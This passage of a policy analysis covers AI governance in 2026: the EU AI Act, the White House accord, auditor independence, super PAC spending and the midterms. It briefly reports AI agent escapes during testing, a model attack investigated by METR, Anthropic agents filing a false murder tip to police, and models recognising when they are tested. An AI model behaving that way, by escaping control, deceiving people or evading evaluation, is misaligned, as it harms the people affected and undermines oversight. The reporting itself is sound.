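### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

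Whether European safeguards remain strong depends partly on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts the summer's incidents out of the Commission's reach. However, the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of development itself. The exemption is a weaker defence for a model already on the market, and OpenAI had released one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. If the lawyers are right, the Act has much the same gap as SB 53, since the worst known incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

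Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, though a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. People familiar with the plan said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so opening proceedings would risk a dispute with Washington.

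## The White House accord and the dispute over who may audit AI companies

The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under a binding law, while the White House asked both companies to police themselves. World Journal reported that the administration was adopting safety advocates' ideas while sidelining the advocates. The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is a good test of that report, because readers can compare its text with advocates' earlier proposals, and because Trump's allies argued openly about who should carry out the audits.

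### The review order of spring 2026

In May, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed administration officials enough that they considered a stronger measure, reviewing frontier models before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened a plan for a 90-day review after David Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and could slow American companies while China raced ahead. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

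Accelerationists objected to a specific feature of the plan and Trump then weakened it, which is fairly good evidence that they changed a federal decision. Safety-minded people can claim a smaller role in bringing the order about. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos drew attention to the danger, although the model's abilities might have alarmed officials anyway. Even a voluntary review was a change for an administration that had scrapped Biden's reporting rule on its first day.

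Officials still expected companies to make the hard decisions. In September one White House official said that executives understood what the voluntary scheme required: "These people are not 12-year-olds." The official added that if companies considered the situation dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

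### What the six companies signed

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to have:

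- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

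The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. None of its four parts requires a company to delay a dangerous model, publish an audit or send one to the government.

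Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Sarah Myers West, who advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden and now co-directs the AI Now Institute, criticized it. She told the Associated Press that the companies' promises to Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. In her view, self-regulation had consistently failed to ensure that companies behaved responsibly, let alone obeyed existing law.

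Several of the accord's ideas were familiar to safety advocates. Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies 17 days earlier, and in July Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits. "Alignment" is safety researchers' term for making a model behave as its developers intend. But listed American companies already need internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors, so a corporate lawyer who had read about the summer's hacking incidents could have designed much the same structure without help from safety researchers. The text is therefore reasonable evidence that the researchers' concerns had reached the White House, but weak evidence that their proposals shaped the accord.

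Amodei, who heads the company most closely associated with AI safety, had lunch at the White House and signed the document. This is also some evidence against the idea that Trump shut safety-minded people out. The people left out were mainly from nonprofits.

### Progress since the signing

In October the White House did not directly answer the Associated Press' questions about how it would monitor the accord. It gave some dates in December. Members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet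 by then.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to bring in outside evaluators, and had done so, before the accord. The deadlines could change more at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta said in October that it had updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models and was working on its board's governance. The accord will have spread a practice that safety advocates wanted if these companies hire auditors who can see more than a finished model, but it will have changed very little if they hire firms that only check whether the right documents exist.

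### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord let the companies choose their auditors, but some of Trump's allies had already tried to influence that choice. In September Sacks wrote on X that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. He later said on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that professional auditors should oversee AI, not non-governmental organisations. Other Trump allies in the technology industry wanted the largest American consulting firms to do the auditing, according to World Journal.

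Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives had similar doubts, and described two of the ties behind them. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's charity, and an Anthropic employee had left to work for METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The marriage also does little to support Sacks's complaint, because it connects METR's investigation to OpenAI, not Anthropic. Christiano's appointment is better evidence that safety-minded people have gained influence, since he helped originate companies' safety frameworks and now sits on the board that controls OpenAI.

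METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell model use. METR's researchers depend on these companies for access, though not for their salaries, and a company could refuse to renew that access after a harsh report.

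Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, soon after Sacks's post. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been responding to him, but it also fits Amodei's promise, six days before the announcement, to bring in evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. The two companies were already partners, and a commitment of that size probably took longer to negotiate than the few days after Sacks's complaint.

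Accenture has a much clearer commercial interest in Anthropic's success than METR does. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on it. Faculty will do the evaluations. It is a British AI company with about 400 staff that Accenture agreed to buy a month later, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Accenture could therefore lose customers if Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous.

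On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that for evaluators to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the second condition. Anthropic later set a similar standard. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators that own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic said it was paying for Accenture's work because the need was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from a common fund or from government.

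The table compares METR and Accenture, as evaluators of Anthropic, with the US government's testing centre.

| | METR | Accenture | US testing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Most internal systems, but not customer data or model architecture | Models and their safeguards, with more limited access than METR | Models that companies agree to share |
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic and Accenture | The federal government |
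| What it can publish | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute in public | Less than METR | Whatever officials allow; it stopped publishing test results in 2026 |
| Size | Six people inside Anthropic | Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture bought it | A small staff and a $10 million budget |
| Main doubt about independence | Personal ties and shared views; reliance on companies for access | Its business selling services based on Claude | Pressure from the White House, to which staff now report informally |

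Consulting firms can assign large teams, they have long experience of checking whether companies follow procedures, and few people would accuse them of belonging to a movement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations miss practical faults, such as how often a model writes insecure software.

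METR has an advantage because its staff have spent years studying how tests of AI can fail, for example when a model recognises that it is being tested. An auditor who checks only whether the company ran the test would miss such a failure. METR has also had access to material that Anthropic keeps from the public. For its review of the company's February 2026 report on automated research, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

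An auditor can still be useful when the company it audits pays it. Companies pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants need licences, follow common standards and may not sell many kinds of consulting to the same client. In Illinois, AI auditors will not face comparable rules until 2028. Until then, an AI auditor's other business with a developer is a more serious concern than it would be in accounting.

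Sacks failed to keep METR out of the leading companies. In October, Anthropic gave METR wider access and stronger publication rights than it gave Accenture, CNA reported, and OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. Other signatories' choices by the end of December will show whether his objections had more influence elsewhere.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which names four leaders who report to Trump and his chief of staff:

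| Leader | Other position | Known view or relevant background |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, the head | Director of National Intelligence | Says "the risk of not being first is high" |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | His agency is investigating AI companies |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Compared the thinking behind warnings of AI catastrophe to that of a death cult |
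| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Former managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |

Only Clayton's and Michael's remarks bear directly on whether AI development should slow down, and they suggest both would oppose a slowdown. Kupor's former firm fought California's SB 1047, but his career there does not show what he thinks now. World Journal also counts Sacks as a member of the Force, but Trump's announcement does not name him. Sacks and Jensen Huang still advise the president. Nobody on the list comes from AI safety research. Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" three weeks earlier.

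The Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Clayton was its chairman during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so he is not hostile to enforcement in general. His group has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. It is supposed to consult public interest groups, so safety nonprofits may still get a hearing. Its main visible work by early December was the meeting about the accord, assuming the "AI task force" in the White House's statement was the Force.

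### Federal investigations

Other parts of the government have been more willing to confront AI companies. After the September lunch at the White House, the FTC said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over dangers to consumers. Unlike the accord, an FTC investigation can lead to legal orders. Ferguson oversees this inquiry while helping to lead a group whose first task is to keep American companies ahead, so his two roles may conflict.

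The White House also took a firmer tone when Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The White House told the Associated Press that reporting and fixing such problems was "not optional", even though Trump had praised the industry's "self-policing" less than two weeks earlier. But the AP's account of the statement does not mention a law requiring Anthropic to comply.

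The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI. The new task force also takes over the work of the one Pam Bondi set up to challenge state AI laws, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December the department published guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. The guidance emphasizes independent testing, continuous monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do without approval, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). It creates no new offence, but a company under investigation would have a reason to show that it had tested its systems properly, which gives independent testing some legal weight that the accord lacks.

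These actions are evidence against the view that the executive branch has ignored AI's dangers. They are much weaker evidence of safety advocates' influence, because these agencies already handled fraud, hacking and harm to consumers, and the summer's incidents gave them an obvious reason to act.

### The charge of too much influence

Many of Trump's allies believe safety advocates have too much power. The Stanford Review makes this argument in the most detail, describing the events of summer 2026 as a premeditated campaign by effective altruists for a government-mandated slowdown.

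Some of the links it lists are on the public record. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Guidelight's Page Hedley had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Encode receives money from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which the Review connects to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. METR began inside an organisation founded by Christiano, who once shared a home with Dario Amodei. The three people who wrote the Hugging Face investigation had all worked for or with groups that effective altruist donors supported.

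The Review also looked closely at Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X. His account there was less than a week old and had no followers, but Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo were among the first to repost him.

These details make it likely that Coxon planned his announcement and told some people in advance. Many whistleblowers do this so that their warnings will be read. The Review cites no message, payment or witness showing that donors or nonprofits directed him, or that the same people planned the letter, the investigation and the resignation together. It infers this from who knew whom and the order of events. The timing is poor evidence in at least one case, because the Review includes the FRONTIER Act in the sequence even though Obernolte and Trahan had published an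 earlier draft in June, before the attack. The Review also treats Steven Adler's past work at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to effective altruism, though that institute exists to promote technological progress.

The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, instead accuses Amodei and Altman of wanting a cartel, in which high compliance costs would keep smaller competitors out and friendly evaluators would approve the incumbents' models. Large companies do sometimes seek such rules, but the main duties in the state laws that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most smaller competitors are exempt from them. The Dossier also cites Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft as defenders of open competition without considering that they too have products to sell.

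AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of the companies are well placed to judge their models. This explains why the ties exist, but people who share training, friends and donors can still make the same mistake without coordinating, so a reader of METR's reports has reason to want a second opinion from outside that circle. METR has taken one precaution at Anthropic, where its embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

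Accelerationists also have a close network. Basu reports that Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include another *All-In* host, David Friedberg, as well as Marc Andreessen and Zuckerberg. Kupor spent years at Andreessen's firm before joining the government. If friendships and shared employers proved improper influence, this network would be as suspect as the effective altruists'. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to many experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead. The federal government weakened the 90-day review after accelerationists objected to it. The Stanford Review identifies no comparable federal decision that effective altruists changed.

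## Campaign money, public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

Most companies and advocacy groups lack David Sacks's access to a president, so they hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising or try to win over voters. The AI industry has far more lobbyists than safety advocates do, but the two sides spent similar sums on the 2026 midterm elections. By then voters were hostile to AI, though more often because of data centres and jobs than because they feared catastrophe.

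### Lobbying since 2023

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu of California said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. The following spring he told Politico that he would first need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to prevent. Meanwhile, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others had been telling lawmakers that strict rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. Their lobbying may have influenced him, but his question was reasonable, and safety advocates had no major incident to cite. The Hugging Face attack gave them one, and Lieu then introduced his AI Kill Switch Act.

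The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, to 460, and hardly changed in 2024, according to OpenSecrets figures in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. It passed 500 in the first half of 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent a few years earlier. The count includes lobbying on data centres and autonomous vehicles, so many of them may never have discussed the safety of frontier models. Public Citizen also found that the vast majority represented corporate interests, which leaves safety groups with a small part of the remainder.

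Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One, reported in Fortune (2026).

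Anthropic's lobbying makes it harder to divide this money into two sides, because some of it helped safety advocates and some served the company's ordinary business interests. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, and its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

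In 2024 lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's campaign had worked, since no AI bill was moving. But lobbyists have an interest in saying so, and Congress passes few bills on any subject. The money seems to have been more useful for stopping bills than for passing them. In 2025, despite record spending, the moratorium on state AI laws that the industry wanted failed in the Senate.

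### The rival super PACs

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The founders modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio as a warning to other politicians.

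Leading the Future says its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year, as HR NEWS reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

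Brad Carson and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart built a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want more regulation. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Sources differ on how much of this came from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cites a person who said the company had given only its initial $20 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at half of the total. Both could be right if Anthropic gave again after June.

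The newsletter Transformer reported that the group could not use Anthropic's donations to influence elections. Restricted donations can still free other money for campaigns, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* lists Dario Amodei among Public First's funders.

The table shows both networks' results in congressional races shortly after the November election, according to NDTV Profit. Public First supplied its own spending figure, and two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

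| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 percent | 59 percent |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight in evenly matched races. Even if its money changes nothing, it should expect 42 winners, one more than Leading the Future had.

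Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the group and a closely linked committee spent that sum on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost her race. Trump carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024.

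Both networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and a little-known candidate can gain more from advertising. They put $50.7 million into primaries, according to an Intercept analysis that HR NEWS describes, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Public First may have helped Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger in North Carolina in March. One of its committees spent more than $1.6 million supporting her, but press accounts disagree about whether the race was close.

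Winning candidates do not always agree with the groups that funded them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. If the group hoped its spending would secure votes against regulation, it secured fewer than 41. The spending may still have helped it get meetings, which are useful when a company wants to weaken a bill.

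### Alex Bores's defeat in New York

Leading the Future's best-known victory came on 23 June 2026, when Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. With 87 percent of votes counted, Micah Lasher led him 39 percent to 35, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, which is also the source for most of the spending figures below.

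| Spender | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |

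NDTV Profit later put Public First's spending on the race at $15 million, almost a quarter of what the network spent on the whole election.

The industry could reasonably claim that it had made an example of Bores. According to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026), he had warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, but so far there is little sign of this. The advertisements against him began in December 2025, and Illinois legislators still passed their audit bill almost unanimously the next spring. After the primaries that day, Axios judged in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that candidates who favoured safety rules were "far from silenced".

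Others think the attacks helped Bores by making him famous. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by four points or less in several May polls. But he also received more than $19 million of support, much of it late in the campaign, so nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the money they attracted.

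A third interpretation is less flattering to safety advocates, who outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and still lost. With Bloomberg's money included, though, the two candidates had roughly equal outside support. Lasher also had the endorsements of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Bores may have been a weaker candidate in that district, in which case the result had little to do with AI.

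The consequences for policy were probably small. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his past work for the data company Palantir. The industry helped to elect Lasher, who supported a national moratorium on building data centres and promised in his victory speech to take no instructions from "the two big AI companies" involved in the race.

The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reported. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Employees had no formal say over Brockman's personal money, so his change of mind is fairly good evidence of their influence. The industry's money had become a liability for candidates by September, when he withdrew the donation, and this may have helped the employees.

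### The November result

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The state gains may matter sooner than those in Congress, because states have passed all the binding American laws on frontier models.

AI was a prominent issue in several of the races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on new data centers. Abbott had once wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but made a late attempt to halt permits. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, who said that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate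 at all" where it needed to.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress. This doesn't show that AI decided the election, because voters can call several issues major and the question combined AI with data centres. Somebody worried only about electricity bills would give the same answer as somebody worried about extinction. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* lists the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' main concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

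Voters gave a clearer verdict in local ballot measures, though only on data centres. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports an Ohio Capital Journal count of 47 measures, in which voters restricted or rejected data centres in 44 of the 45 contests with complete results. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 of 41. The difference may come from whether each count includes votes on zoning for particular sites. In both counts, the only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

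The margins were often large. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 percent of voters backed a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Piqua voted two to one for a ban and also recalled three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta. However, these places are not representative of the country, because residents mostly organise such votes where a project has already angered them. Many measures were also narrower than a full ban, applying only to data centres above a certain size or only for 180 days.

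Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and developers can look for other sites. If enough places refuse data centres, companies will have less computing power for training, which some safety advocates would welcome. But a company can still train a dangerous model in any town that accepts its data centre, and none of these limits requires anyone to test the model.

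### What voters are worried about

The best evidence on why people oppose data centres comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The survey asked respondents to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28 percent), followed by quality of life (15 percent), broad distrust of AI or its industry (13 percent), and the cost of electricity and water (10 percent). Even if everyone who expressed distrust was worried about an AI catastrophe, which is unlikely, they would be a small part of the opposition.

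Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with the issue winning votes for Democrats, but a single survey cannot show which came first. Some people may have turned against data centres because the candidate they already preferred opposed them.

Many Americans say they are worried when pollsters ask directly about severe risks. The Gallup result in the table comes from Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, and David Shor's figures come from thezvi. All the questions except Gallup's are paraphrased.

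| Poll | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | September 2025 | US adults | Should the government "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly? | 80 percent yes |
| The Conversation's researchers | August 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Do you support or oppose data centres in your community? | 65 percent opposed |
| David Shor | September 2026 | US voters | How likely is AI to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years? | 80 percent very or somewhat likely |
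| David Shor | September 2026 | US voters | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64 percent very or somewhat likely |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | Midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds more harm |

Some of the poll questions are worded in ways that favor safety advocates. Gallup asked about data security in the same question as AI safety, and slower development has no obvious downside for the person answering. In Shor's question about survival, a person who thinks it "somewhat likely" that AI "could" pose a threat may be only mildly concerned. But Shor also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after reminding people of the risk from China. That is a harder test of support because voters heard the industry's main objection before answering.

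Shor's ranking of AI at 22nd of 39 issues dates from that September. The exit poll's 56 percent two months later may reflect a rise since then, or only the difference between asking about one named issue and ranking a long list. In a Marquette poll before the election, Wisconsin voters put data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

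### Why support seldom becomes law

Because AI ranks low among voters' priorities, politicians can agree with voters about it and then do nothing, and few people will punish them. An AI company cares about every clause of a bill and will still be lobbying when the public has lost interest. A company that opposes a federal law also has an easier job than the law's supporters, because it needs to block the bill at only one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the election when he reminded "failed" candidates of the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

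The ballot measures removed most of these obstacles because residents could vote on a specific rule about a building they would see every day. Americans cannot vote directly on federal law, and a frontier model's safety is much harder to picture than a data centre. Voters also want different things from AI regulation. Cheaper electricity would satisfy some and job protection would satisfy others, even without any rule on dangerous capabilities.

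Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Such a panel could give safety advocates one place to make their case, whereas existing committees will each handle part of the subject.

Members of Congress are at least paying attention. More than two dozen from both parties joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. METR's president and Daniel Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, and one senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself, according to an observer whom thezvi quotes. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit's source that members now fear voters more than the industry's money. He works for a progressive advocacy group and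 would like this to be true, but Brockman's withdrawal and Graham's defeat suggest that candidates have reason to take his claim seriously.

Delay could make advocates' work harder. Barnett rates society's growing dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Voters who dislike AI today may be less willing to restrict it once their jobs or medical care rely on it.

### A wider base and other donors

Some people in AI safety think the field is to blame for its own weak popular support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that advocates long preferred private meetings and technical blog posts to public campaigns. They were cautious because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on its dangers did help inspire OpenAI's founding. But lobbyists and populists then shaped public debate without them. In March 2026,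 at most a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office to demand an end to the race.

In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about two years earlier, "being too insular" was among the most common answers to a question about the field's mistakes. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First recommends starting with people's existing worries about jobs and bills, since people with those worries do not necessarily dismiss the larger danger. Advocates have resisted this because they fear that everyday concerns would push catastrophic risk out of legislation.

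The election gave some support to both sides of the debate over building a broad coalition. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry, and they are more likely to consider safety rules than the Republicans they replaced. But the measures voters passed were about land and electricity, as sceptics had feared. Safety advocates would probably do best to join such coalitions with a specific demand, such as compulsory audits, because otherwise their allies can declare victory without them.

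Public First's funding is a separate weakness. The network can match the industry's spending largely because people who profit from AI fund it. Opponents can therefore describe a fight over public safety as a feud between Anthropic and OpenAI, as Lasher in effect did when he rejected both companies. Because the network depends on Anthropic's circle, it would also find it awkward to support a policy that threatened the company, such as the pause that Bernie Sanders wants. It could lose much of its budget if a few donors changed their minds.

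Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC that started in June, presents itself as a direct opponent of industry groups. It spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Unions, consumer groups and small donors could make the movement less dependent on AI wealth. But they would expect a say in its priorities, and many of them care more about jobs and prices than about extinction.
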